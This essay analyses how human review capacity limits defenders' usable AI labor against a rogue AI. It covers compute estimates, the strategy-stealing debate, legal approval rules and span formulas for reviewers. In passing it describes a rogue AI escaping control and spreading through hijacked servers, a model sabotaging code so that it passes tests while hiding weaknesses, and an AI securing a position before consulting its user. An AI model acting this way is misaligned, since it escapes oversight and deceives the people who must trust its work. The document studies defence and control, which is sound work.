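# Human review capacity as a limit on defenders' usable AI labor

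## Why more computing power may not mean more usable AI workers

Human review capacity is the number of consequential AI actions that a pool of qualified people can properly approve or reject in an hour. Any organisation that lets AI systems do real work has this limit, because it is easier to copy software than to add people with the right knowledge and authority. The limit matters most in a scenario that worries AI safety researchers, in which a *rogue AI* (a system that acts outside its developers' and operators' control and for its own ends) is spreading through other people's computers. The *defenders* who oppose it are companies, governments, laboratories and software maintainers that use AI within the law and answer for the results. They would probably own far more computing power than the rogue AI, but their review capacity could limit how much of it they turn into useful work.

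The hopeful argument starts from the fact that anyone with enough chips can run many copies of an AI model at once. Here, one *AI worker* means one running copy doing a task. Suppose defenders hold 99% of the world's AI computing power, the rogue AI holds 1%, and both sides run models of similar ability and efficiency. The defenders can then run 99 AI workers for each one the rogue AI runs. This ratio is the *raw compute lead*, and at 99 to 1 it looks close to decisive. For every rogue copy looking for a vulnerability in a hospital network, 99 defender copies could be looking for the same vulnerability to fix it.

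### From chips to AI workers

The forum post *Counting AGIs* calculates the number of AI workers by dividing the available computing power by the computing power needed to run one system. Both quantities take some work to estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, goes through the steps for OpenAI in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, using inputs from around September 2025.

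Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI was 19 trillion tokens a day, or roughly 220 million every second. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The estimate starts from OpenAI's chips, which were equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. About 480,000 of these ran finished models, while the rest trained or tested new ones. At realistic efficiency, those 480,000 chips perform around 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably needed between 100 and 600 billion operations per token, which gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check against usage data, about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at some 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for other software that calls the model, comes to 20 trillion tokens.

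The last step, converting tokens into days of work, is the least certain, and Epoch AI tried two methods. The first assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, so an eight-hour day of human thought comes to some 240,000 tokens, and a daily output of 19 trillion tokens would match 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed more tokens than a person to do the same work. On software tasks that take a human an hour, from tests by the evaluation group METR, it typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. By this second method, a workday takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and the same daily output matches only 2.4 to 24 million people. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides the company's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, gives around 100,000.

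These are workers only for tasks that the models could already do, and their number depends on how one defines a worker. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), from the personal blog 01.me and a weaker source, assumed that a worker produces 100 tokens a second and estimated 6.8 million workers for the entire world in early 2026, about as many as Epoch AI had found for OpenAI alone. Part of the difference is that the blog counts copies running at the same moment, while Epoch AI spreads 24 hours of chip output over eight-hour workdays.

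The newest estimate is much larger. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that currently limits chip production, to estimate how many chips the industry could build from 2025 through 2027. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, those chips could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most capable models. With cheaper models, the same hardware could run nearly 2 billion at the upper bound, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Slow data center construction could delay this growth, while efficiency gains speed it up. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could support nearly 1.8 times as many AI workers.

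Most of this uncertainty doesn't affect the 99-to-1 argument. If a day's work takes ten times as many tokens as Epoch AI thought, both sides lose nine tenths of their workers and the ratio stays the same. The uncertainty does matter when people have to review the work, because the number of qualified people doesn't depend on the token count. The low end of the newest range is 33 million workers. If defenders had 99% of them, and each needed one ten-minute decision from a person per day (an invented figure, chosen to be modest), defenders would need about 680,000 people reviewing for eight hours a day. At the high end of the range, they would need about 3.5 million.

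### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave a more careful version of the hopeful argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He imagined a world in which unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals are not those of the people it affects, controls 1% of all resources and humans control the rest. He then divided the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group acquires influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI, and humans together should keep 99% of all influence. Christiano credited this reasoning to Jessica Taylor, who had worked it out for games in which the players' shares add up to a fixed total.

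The argument depends on that "if", and the strategy-stealing assumption is an attempt to state it exactly. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of "flexible influence". This is influence that people can decide how to use later, which matters because they do not yet know what they want in the long run. The word "stealing" comes from game theory. Christiano explained in the comments that an aligned AI would run whatever search for good plans its rival had run and find equally good ones, rather than watch the rival and copy it.

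Christiano did not think the assumption was strictly true. He listed eleven ways it could fail, but still considered it "a good enough approximation that we can basically act as if it's true". The first, and in his view the most important, is a failure to align AI at all. A shortage of human decision time is not on the list, but two entries come near it. One is that an AI that serves people has to keep them alive and able to tell it what they want, while its rival does not. The other is that an agent with no scruples about how it gains resources may gain more than one that has them. Christiano also pointed out that a majority need not copy a minority's strategy when it can stop the minority from doing harm. This is closer to what defenders would be doing, though a person often has to authorise that too.

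The computer engineer Wei Dai replied beneath the post that the argument contained "a fundamental tension". Christiano's AI was supposed to be corrigible, meaning it should respect its user's wishes and accept correction. But users make mistakes that an ideal strategist would not. An AI that goes along with those mistakes will do worse than one that pursues its goals directly with superhuman planning, and worse still when hostile AIs exploit the errors. For example, a user who fails to understand a subtle strategy can hardly approve its use.

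Christiano replied that Wei Dai had misunderstood the instructions. The user would tell the AI something like "make money and keep me in control of the money", or more broadly "acquire influence I can use for anything", rather than telling it to start a car company because car companies sound profitable. An AI with such a broad goal would need little guidance along the way. Elsewhere in the thread, Christiano wrote that one natural strategy was for the AI to secure a strong position first and consult the user afterwards.

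Wei Dai objected that Christiano seemed to mean narrow instructions when arguing for safety and broad ones when arguing for competitiveness. Christiano replied that the relevant preferences were the ones users would hold on reflection, whatever they might say on the spot. In another branch of the discussion, Christiano argued that if users expect their rivals' resources to prove more useful, their own AI would do better by gathering what the rivals gather. Christiano added that the argument might be missing something and that there might be little time to continue the discussion. Wei Dai answered that a person playing chess against a superhuman program may know that the program is taking the better squares, but that this knowledge doesn't help unless the person hands every move to a program of their own that plays directly to win. Christiano did not reply to the chess example in that thread.

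Wei Dai's objection is about the quality of human judgment. The review limit rests on a weaker premise, that people have only so many hours to judge proposals, even if they judge every one perfectly. Christiano's answer addresses both problems, and it is a good answer wherever an AI can act first and ask later. An AI that quietly accumulates money for its owner can do that, but one changing the software on somebody else's water plant usually can't, because it needs permission first. The strength of Christiano's answer therefore depends on what kinds of actions defence involves.

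### Where the waiting comes from

Many AI products already spend much of their time idle. 01.me describes the usual pattern as command and response, in which the system does what it was told, stops, and waits for the next instruction. The waiting is a nuisance in an office, but in a contest with a rogue AI it puts the defenders at a disadvantage, because the rogue AI has no supervisor to wait for.

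Once an AI plans better than the people overseeing it, being able to act without waiting for their decisions gives it a speed advantage over every closely supervised competitor. High-frequency trading is a small precedent, since firms let algorithms buy and sell without a person approving each trade. But a trading algorithm chooses from a few predefined actions, and its owners can limit the damage beforehand. An AI worker repairing unfamiliar systems under attack has no such predefined set of actions. Defenders are also tempted to remove human review to gain the same speed, which would restore the number of AI workers they can use but give up the control that separates their AI from the rogue one.

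Defenders have reason to hesitate before relying on their own AI. A rogue AI at large is evidence that developers can't reliably tell trustworthy systems from untrustworthy ones, and the defenders' models may come from the same company as the escaped one or be near copies of it. Defenders might therefore limit their AI to simple, predictable tasks, or switch off their most capable systems when they need them most. The less they trust an AI worker, the more of its actions they want a person to check first, so distrust leads to a shortage of reviewers. Even if defenders fully trusted their AI, law, contracts and ownership would still require people to approve some actions.

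A *gated action* is one that is not allowed to take effect until a reviewer approves it. A *reviewer* is a person who is both able to judge the action and authorized to approve it. The *gated share* is the fraction of a defender's AI labor that must go into work ending in gated actions for the whole effort to succeed. When this share is close to zero, the review limit hardly matters.

*Review time* is the human time that one gated action takes, including any later correction of errors that got through. If it is ten minutes, a reviewer can decide six actions an hour, and 50 reviewers have a *review capacity* of 300 actions an hour. If each AI worker on gated work finishes one action an hour, one reviewer can keep up with six workers, which is the reviewer's *span*. *Utilization* is the fraction of reviewers' available time that incoming work takes up, so 225 actions an hour would put these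 50 reviewers at 75%. A defender with chips for 4,000 workers on such work would get approved results from only 300 of them. The *effective compute lead* is the ratio of the defender's workers whose output can be approved and used to the rogue AI's workforce, and it can be far smaller than the raw lead, which counts all of the defender's workers.

### Throughput and delay

Human approval slows AI workers in two ways, which people who complain about it often confuse. It limits throughput, the number of decisions reviewers can make per hour, and it adds delay, the time between a worker's request and the answer. The two problems have different remedies, and spare computing power helps with only one of them.

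A large lead in raw computing power can make up for approval delays, as long as the tasks are independent and the reviewers can keep up. If an AI worker prepares an action for an hour and then waits 30 minutes for approval, it is idle a third of the time. The defender can have it start another task while it waits, or run 50% more workers to recover the lost output. Running more workers requires more computing power, which defenders have plenty of.

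Running more AI workers does not shorten the delays within a single chain of steps. If a repair needs 20 approvals one after another, at 30 minutes each, it spends ten hours waiting however many other workers are running. If an intruder moves to a new machine every five minutes, permission that arrives after half an hour is too late to stop the spread, and the defender can only clean up. The faster a model works, the more work it loses during each pause. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario written in 2025, projected that a leading company could run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. At that speed, a worker paused for ten minutes loses the equivalent of more than eight hours of human thinking.

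More chips do not raise the throughput limit. The 50 reviewers above can decide 300 actions an hour whether the defender runs 300 workers on gated work or 300,000, and every worker beyond the first 300 only lengthens the queue. Adding reviewers or cutting review time does raise the limit. Letting workers act first and ask later, as Christiano proposed, removes the delay, but it relieves the throughput limit only if people can postpone the checks until the contest is over or never do them. If people have to check each action the same day, each check still takes ten minutes.

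## Which defensive actions wait for human approval

Suppose an AI worker at a water utility finds a flaw in the control software and writes a fix. An engineer could read the fix and approve it before it goes live. Or the fix could go live at once, and the engineer could inspect it the next morning. Or nobody could look at it unless something breaks, in which case the head of operations answers for the damage. People call all three human oversight, but the fix is a gated action only in the first case, where it has to wait for approval.

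Inspecting a fix afterwards takes an engineer as much time as approving it beforehand, but the engineer can do it at a quiet hour while the AI worker moves on to something else. If fixes arrive faster than the engineers can inspect them, the backlog keeps growing, and the utility has to slow its AI workers down or leave most of their work uninspected.

Accountability on its own takes almost no reviewer time until something goes wrong. For example, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) makes commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for protecting civil liberties when the military and intelligence services use AI, but that passage does not require them to approve each use in advance.

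In military writing, a person is "in the loop" if a weapon can't engage a target until that person agrees, and "on the loop" if the weapon proceeds by itself while the person watches and can intervene, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains. A supervisor on the loop doesn't make the machine wait for approval, but watching it can fill a working day just as approving its actions would.

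### Where the duty to ask comes from

In cyber defence, the approval that defenders can do least about is the consent of the machine's owner. The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. It also prohibits sending code or commands that intentionally damage a computer without authorization. A repair that would be routine maintenance with the owner's consent can therefore be a crime without it. Companies can lawfully monitor their own networks and block malicious traffic there, but offensive operations typically take place on someone else's network, as Lawfare points out.

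This matters a great deal against a rogue AI, which would probably be running on hacked servers and stolen cloud accounts belonging to innocent people. Defenders who traced it to 5,000 such machines would need permission from each owner, or from a public authority that could overrule the owners. Aspen Digital's *So You Want to Hack Back* says the prevailing reading of the law is that private parties may not hack back at all. It also warns that a counterattack can damage connected systems uninvolved in the original attack.

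Some defensive techniques fall close to the legal line, such as the beacon, a marker hidden in a file that reports the file's location after someone steals it. In Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits*, John Carlin, who chairs the national security practice at the law firm Paul Weiss, said beacons fall in a "grayer area". Using a beacon to cause damage comes closer to a traditional hack back. An AI worker may therefore need approval from a lawyer as well as an engineer before it plants one.

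The American government has begun to loosen the ban. On August 12, 2026, Trump signed a memorandum that sets up a framework for private companies to conduct offensive cyber operations against foreign criminal organizations, according to Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* (2026). Companies in the program could strike back on behalf of hacking victims, according to Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to 'Hack Back'* (2026). The memorandum appears to rely on an exemption in the anti-hacking law, in Lawfare's reading, and no court has tested that defence. Companies would still need permission, but from the government rather than the machine's owner. The program probably would not cover a rogue AI, since an escaped system on American servers with no gang behind it is neither foreign nor obviously a criminal organization.

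Liability leads people to seek approval even for actions the law allows. A company may lawfully repair a customer's system under contract and still have to pay if the repair takes the system down. An AI worker can't pay damages or go to prison, so the company wants a person with the right standing to make the decision. Intrusions carry both civil and criminal liability. Stener's *Delegating Hacking Back* reports that Congress has twice declined to pass a bill that would have let victims hack back, citing concerns about immunity, foreign policy and the difficulty of identifying the attacker.

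Laws written specifically for AI affect cyber defenders less than one might expect. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to build "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they run, including by overriding or stopping them. This mostly puts a person on the loop. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two competent and authorized people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act counts AI safety components in critical infrastructure as high-risk, but its preamble excludes components that serve only cybersecurity, so much of the AI that protects a power grid from cyberattacks would fall outside Article 14.

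These duties do not yet apply because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. For systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, the date moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI inside products that already fall under safety law, such as machinery, the date is now August 2, 2028. The European Commission's original proposal included Article 14 among the duties to postpone, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*.

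The main U.S. rule on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before the military fields them. These officials approve a type of weapon rather than each shot, so their workload depends on how many designs the military wants, not on how many copies it builds or how often they fire.

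The directive also requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Nobody has settled what that means. In 2016, American diplomats at the United Nations said the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation. The directive is the best-known American policy on autonomous force, but it does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, and most of a fight against a rogue AI would probably take place in cyberspace. Other rules and orders govern military cyber operations.

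Parts of the 2023 text may no longer hold. The June 2026 memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the "compressed" timetable and warned of friendly fire and civilian harm if the new version weakened safeguards, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The same month, a Senate committee approved a draft bill that would write the human judgment standard and the review process into law. The bill would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

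The last reason to require human approval is distrust of the AI's own judgment. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) told the Australian government in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that AI agents fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks, misstate their confidence and react to small changes in wording. They argue that this unreliability affects how willing organizations are to deploy agents. An organization can build approval checkpoints into the software that turns a model's output into actions, so that the agent stops at chosen steps until someone agrees. How much distrust is reasonable depends on the work. In programming, tests can check the result and errors surface quickly, while in law a qualified practitioner has to assess it. That should make a software fix easier to release without approval than a legal judgment about whose machine a defender may enter. Tests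 are weaker protection if the defender suspects its own model of sabotage, because a capable model can write code that passes them but contains a hidden weakness.

### Defensive tasks from least to most gated

These pressures add up differently for different tasks. The table gives the usual arrangement, and each row has exceptions.

| Task | Approval before each action? | Who can give it |
|---|---|---|
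| Reading logs | No, once the AI has access | The network's owner |
| Searching one's own code for flaws | No | The code's owner |
| Patching one's own code | Often, by company rule | Engineers responsible for that code |
| Patching other people's code | Yes | The software's maintainers, then whoever runs it |
| Disconnecting machines | Depends on what the machines do | The owner's security and operations staff, or the network provider |
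| Entering machines one does not own | Yes, by law | The machine's owner, a court or an authorized agency |
| Using force | Depends on the weapon and the target | Military commanders and operators |

Reading logs changes nothing on the machine, so a mistake usually causes nothing worse than a false alarm. A person has to grant access, and a lawyer may have to check the logs for personal data, but after that a thousand AI workers can read the logs as easily as one. Searching one's own code is similar, because AI workers can attack a test copy of the program all night without putting customers at risk.

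The gated share of AI labor is larger than the list of tasks suggests, because a flaw that nobody fixes is worth little to a defender. Take a company with 100 AI workers, of which 20 read logs, 60 search for flaws and 20 write patches. If engineers must approve every patch, the gated share is 80%, because the searchers supply the patch writers and so their labor also ends in gated actions. If the company lets patches go live once they pass its tests, the gated share falls to zero. The gated share doesn't determine how many decisions the engineers must make. If the 60 searchers find six real flaws a day, the engineers have only six patches to approve, and even an 80% gated share causes little trouble.

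A company that patches its own code mostly sets its own rules for approving changes. Many software teams require a second engineer to read every change, but they can drop that requirement whenever they like. When defenders patch someone else's code, the maintainers, often a few volunteers with too little time, must accept the patch, and then every organization that runs the software must install it. Publishing the patch also shows the rogue AI where the flaw is, so the AI can attack everyone who hasn't installed the patch yet. Delays are therefore particularly dangerous here, and the defender who wrote the patch can do little to shorten them.

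Disconnecting a machine is technically simple and usually reversible, but approval can be difficult when other equipment depends on it. A security analyst at a hospital may be sure that a computer is infected but not know that it runs the infusion pumps, while a nurse who knows about the pumps can't judge the infection. In such cases, the competence and authority needed to review the action are split among two or three people, and the AI worker has to wait for all of them to answer. For an office laptop, one analyst is enough, or no reviewer is needed at all. Cloud companies can also cut off customers under their terms of service, which gives a handful of firms authority over a large share of the world's servers.

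Entering a stranger's machine requires the owner's consent or some form of public authority. In 2021 a judge authorized the FBI to delete back doors from hundreds of American email servers without asking each owner. Hackers had left the back doors there, and the owners had not removed them. Private victims who can't get consent have to rely on law enforcement, which Stener describes as under-resourced and overburdened.

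Force belongs at the top of the ranking because its mistakes can kill people, but the approval rules vary by weapon. An operator has to choose the target for a semi-autonomous weapon, while an autonomous weapon with the necessary approvals can engage targets without further approval. The directive also waives the senior review for some operator-supervised defensive weapons, including those that protect bases and crewed ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided they engage objects such as incoming missiles and not people. A missile defence system in that category can have more freedom to act than a company's AI worker has to delete malware from another organisation's server.

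### Who can approve, and how many people that is

Workforce statistics count people by job, not by what they may approve, so they give only an upper limit on the number of reviewers. ISC2, which certifies security professionals, estimated in its 2024 workforce study that about 5.5 million people worked in cybersecurity worldwide. In the earlier calculation, where each AI worker needed one ten-minute decision a day, defenders needed between 680,000 and 3.5 million full-time reviewers. Drawing them all from this profession would take between an eighth and nearly two thirds of its workforce.

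The usable number is much smaller, because reviewers can approve actions only within their own organizations. A security engineer at a bank in Toronto may understand a flaw in a Brazilian water plant and can advise on it, but someone at the plant has to approve the repair. The five million specialists are spread over hundreds of thousands of organizations, and spare time at one doesn't shorten the queue at another. Even a large company may have few reviewers for any one system, since the only people who know an old billing program may be two engineers close to retirement.

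The pools of reviewers are even smaller where the law assigns approval to public officials. Federal magistrate judges handle most federal search warrants in the United States, and fewer than 600 of them work full-time. Under Directive 3000.09, four offices share the senior reviews of autonomous weapons, and three of them take part in each decision. So few reviewers can keep up when one decision covers a whole weapon program, but they could not if each of a million AI workers needed its own warrant.

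Governments have also struggled to fill the oversight posts they already have. By February 2026, the Pentagon office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten authorized positions, according to a Government Accountability Office audit reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). This is only indirect evidence about review capacity, because the office oversees policy and doesn't approve individual actions. The Pentagon's testing office, which the Senate bill would make responsible for checking autonomous weapons, faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds.

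The June 2026 memorandum directs agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI specialists, and it orders work to begin on a reserve of outside experts whom the government could call on. Such a reserve could supply expertise quickly, but authorizing those experts to approve defensive actions would take longer, because someone would first have to decide which actions they may approve and who answers for their mistakes.

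### How much of the gate is a choice

Defenders already let machines take many actions without human approval. Google has said that Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. Checking each one for a single second would take over 500,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Gmail can block messages without this check because a wrongly blocked one usually stays in a spam folder until its owner finds it. Phones and browsers also install security updates overnight. Microsoft's Defender software can cut an infected computer off from the rest of a network, or disable a hijacked account, before any analyst has seen the alert.

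These examples show that defensive actions don't always need human review beforehand. Owners consented once, when they installed the product or signed the contract, and the product can take only a few kinds of action. Owners have also tolerated serious mistakes. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike passed the company's automated checks and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike kept automatic updates but began releasing them in stages and gave customers more control over when they arrive.

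Militaries make similar choices about which actions wait for human approval. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out an entire mission by itself, and the company has advertised it with an operator "on the loop", supervising the drone. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still decides whether to attack, so in practice the person is "in the loop", and the attack waits for approval. Israel's Harpy drone could already find and attack radar emitters on its own in the early 1990s. The Pentagon makes an exception for defence against saturation attacks, letting a weapon fire under human supervision when waiting for a person would mean losing a ship.

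A company can drop some approval requirements immediately. It can let its AI workers patch its own software and isolate its own laptops without asking, and it probably should if it is losing to a rogue AI. Spam filters and trading algorithms are weaker precedents for letting AI workers repair unfamiliar systems, but a company could still allow certain kinds of repair without approval and require approval for the rest.

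The company can't give itself permission to act on other people's machines. Reid and colleagues draw the same boundary for AI agents. An organization that governs every agent in a system can impose its own controls, but on a platform it shares with others it depends on common rules. On the open internet, there may be no governing authority. Defenders have to work in all three settings when a rogue AI spreads through other people's computers.

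Legislators and presidents can change who may give permission, but they work slowly compared with software. The program for private cyber operations was not yet operating when Trump signed the memorandum in August 2026. Its procedures were due around October 11 and its first status report around February 8, 2027, according to ComplexDiscovery's *A program that does not exist yet*. The government doesn't have to publish either document.

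## Calculating how many AI workers one reviewer can support

An engineer who must approve every patch can keep only a limited number of AI workers busy. That number depends on how often each worker needs a decision, how long each decision takes, and how much time the engineer has for decisions each day. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says it is crucial to find out how many AI agents one expert can reliably oversee, and notes that the answer for human managers varies with the goal and the field. No single number fits every job, but a short formula gives the number for a particular one.

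### The span formula

Suppose each AI worker produces *a* gated actions per hour and each action takes *r* hours of a reviewer's time. One worker then uses *a* × *r* hours of review for every hour it runs. A reviewer who can spend a fraction *u* of the time on review supplies *u* hours of it per hour on duty. Dividing what the reviewer supplies by what one worker uses gives the reviewer's span:

span = *u* / (*a* × *r*)

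If each AI worker finishes one gated action every two hours (*a* = 0.5) and each action takes 15 minutes to review (*r* = 0.25), each worker needs 0.125 hours (7.5 minutes) of review per hour. A reviewer who spends 80% of their time on review (*u* = 0.8) therefore has a span of 0.8 / 0.125 = 6.4 AI workers. The other 20% covers meetings, the reviewer's own work, and the slack needed to keep waiting times from growing long.

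Review takes longer than reading. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, count the time an operator needs to get oriented, decide what to do and express the decision. *r* should also include the time spent on later repairs. If one approved action in 20 goes wrong and the reviewer needs two hours to fix it, the average *r* rises from 15 to 21 minutes and the span drops to 4.6.

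The figure of 6.4 AI workers per reviewer also counts only reviewers who are on duty. Software can run all 168 hours of the week, while a person works about 40. If the AI workers run day and night at the same pace, each reviewer on the payroll supports only about 1.5 of them.

The span can also be very large. The company described earlier had 60 AI workers searching for flaws and 20 writing patches, and together they produced six patches a day. At 15 minutes each, those patches take 90 minutes to review. A reviewer with 6.4 hours a day for review could therefore support about 340 such workers, because most of their labor goes into finding flaws to patch and leaves little to review.

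### Fan-out: when the machine stops for review

Robotics researchers worked on the same problem when they wanted one operator to run several robots. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, defined *fan-out* as the number of robots a person can operate effectively at once. They calculated it from neglect time, which is how long a robot stays useful without attention, and interaction effort, which is roughly how long the operator needs to deal with it:

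fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect time) / interaction effort

With two hours of neglect time and 15 minutes of interaction, fan-out is 2.25 / 0.25 = 9. An operator who spends 80% of their time interacting with the machines can handle 7.2 of them, compared with 6.4 under the span formula.

The results differ because neglect and interaction alternate in the fan-out formula, so a worker starts its next two hours only when the reviewer has finished. Each worker then needs a decision every two and a quarter hours instead of every two, and the reviewer can support slightly more workers. The difference always equals *u*, so it never exceeds one worker. The larger number of workers doesn't increase output. On average, 0.8 of the 7.2 workers are idle during review and 6.4 are working, so the reviewer makes 3.2 decisions an hour under either formula.

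Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, explicitly included the pause in the calculation. They calculated fan-out by dividing a robot's activity time by its interaction time, where activity time is neglect time plus any part of the interaction during which the robot keeps working. A car moves the whole time its driver is steering, but its neglect time is close to zero, so one person can't drive two at once. An AI worker that stops for review is active only during its two hours of neglect, which gives a fan-out of 8, or 6.4 for a reviewer at 80%. Unlike the 2003 formula, this one doesn't count the worker under review.

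Both formulas treat the time per interaction as fixed, although Olsen and Goodrich expected it to rise with the number of robots. The operator has to pick which robot to help next and then recall what it was doing. They thought the need to recall this was probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were. If every AI worker assigned to a reviewer added one minute to each 15-minute review (an invented figure), the span in the example would fall from 6.4 to 4.8.

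### Garicano's span: when the worker asks for help

Economists reached nearly the same formula by studying firms. In a model that Luis Garicano introduced in 2000, workers handle routine problems and pass the ones they can't solve to a more knowledgeable manager. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, extended it to AI agents. Each question takes *h* units of the manager's time, and each worker meets one problem per unit of time. A manager who does nothing else can therefore support this many workers:

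span = 1 / (*h* × share of problems passed up)

Garicano's formula is the span formula with *u* set to 1 and *a* split into the number of problems a worker meets and the share it passes to a manager. If an AI worker meets one problem an hour and passes half of them to a manager, who spends a quarter of an hour on each, the span is 1 / (0.25 × 0.5) = 8. If the manager spends 80% of the time answering questions, the span is again 6.4. A question takes the manager just as long when the manager doesn't know the answer, just as a reviewer may spend 15 minutes on a patch and then reject it.

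In Garicano's model, workers ask a manager for help when they can't solve a problem, so more knowledge lets each manager support many more workers. If workers can solve 90% of problems instead of 50%, they ask a fifth as often, and the manager's span rises from 8 workers to 40. But an AI worker must request approval for a gated action even when it is correct and confident, so a better AI model alone won't reduce the number of requests.

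Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is abundant, so human time is the scarce input whenever people and AI agents work together. In their model, surplus agents work alone, solving the problems they can and abandoning the rest. A defender's surplus AI workers can do the same only on ungated tasks.

Better AI can reduce the span at first. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) models a firm whose workers use generative AI. In the model, a manager's best span can shrink as the automation improves and grow only later. The span formula suggests one way this could happen with AI workers. Suppose they become twice as fast, and the share of problems they pass to the reviewer falls from 50% to 40%. Each now asks for help 0.8 times an hour instead of 0.5, so the reviewer's span drops from 6.4 to 4. If the share later falls to 20%, the span rises to 8.

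### Why decisions per hour is the better measure

If the AI workers in the original example become twice as fast, each finishes a gated action every hour and the span halves to 3.2. The reviewer still makes 3.2 decisions an hour, because that rate is *u* / *r* and doesn't depend on the workers' speed. The defender gets the same approved output from half as many workers and can use the computing power that ran the other half for ungated work.

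Olsen and Wood saw much the same pattern when they varied the speed of simulated robots. Eight people competed for prizes by steering robots through mazes to find targets. When the simplest robots moved twice as fast, fan-out fell from 2.54 to 1.21, while the calculated effort per interaction barely changed. Doubling the speed of robots that could bounce off obstacles cut fan-out by only 30%, from 4.44 to 3.11, as their periods of independent activity shortened by a similar percentage. Much of the human effort was mental, so Olsen and Wood inferred it from fan-out and activity time instead of timing it. The result is therefore consistent with the equation but doesn't measure human effort separately.

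A large span can therefore be a bad sign. Olsen and Goodrich pointed out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, even if this makes it worse at its job. Similarly, a company could double its ratio of AI workers to reviewers by running the AI workers on slower chips. The number of decisions each reviewer can make per hour would not change, so it is a better way to state the limit.

### What more capable AI can change

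The table shows how different improvements in the AI workers affect the reviewer in the example. The last column compares the total useful work the reviewer can support with the amount at the starting point.

| Change to the AI workers | Span | Decisions per hour | Useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 3.2 | 1 |
| They work twice as fast | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1 |
| They pass up half as many decisions | 12.8 | 3.2 | 2 |
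| Each decision takes half as long to review | 12.8 | 6.4 | 2 |
| Each approved action is worth twice as much | 6.4 | 3.2 | 2 |

How much AI workers can reduce the number of decisions they pass up to people depends on why people are checking them. If the reason is that the workers are unreliable, the reduction could be large. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, calculates how often a person must check a long task to keep the chance of success between checks at 80% or more. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a check is needed every 22 steps. A worker taking 11 steps an hour would then need one every two hours, as in the example. At 99.9%, the interval grows to 223 steps, or about 20 hours, and the span rises from 6.4 to about 65. Liang describes the effect of capability on checking as only logarithmic, but that understates the effect in this calculation, where reducing errors tenfold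 allows roughly ten times as many steps between checks.

Review time is harder to push towards zero. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) models a manager who spends some time on each worker, part of which AI can save. The rest is a floor, *f*, spent choosing between materially different courses of action when nobody can easily try them out first. Without a floor, the number of workers per manager can grow indefinitely, but if *f* is above zero, it can never exceed 1/*f*, however much AI the firm adds.

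In the example, each AI worker needs 0.125 hours of review per hour. If AI can save at most half of that, one reviewer can support at most 12.8 AI workers. Farach assumed these minimum review times rather than measuring them, and warns that applying the model to people who supervise AI agents needs a separate test. The minimum for gated actions applies to each decision, so if AI workers asked for approval twice as often, the limit would fall to 6.4.

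When trials are easy to run, spare computing power can save some review time. AI workers can try five versions of a repair on a test copy of the program and show the engineer the results. Better interfaces help too. In a controlled study of 16 people, *ParallelPilot* (2026) found that an interface for supervising parallel coding agents let participants run more agents at once and complete more work with less effort on tracking. But some participants felt less familiar with the code, which could make a difficult review slower.

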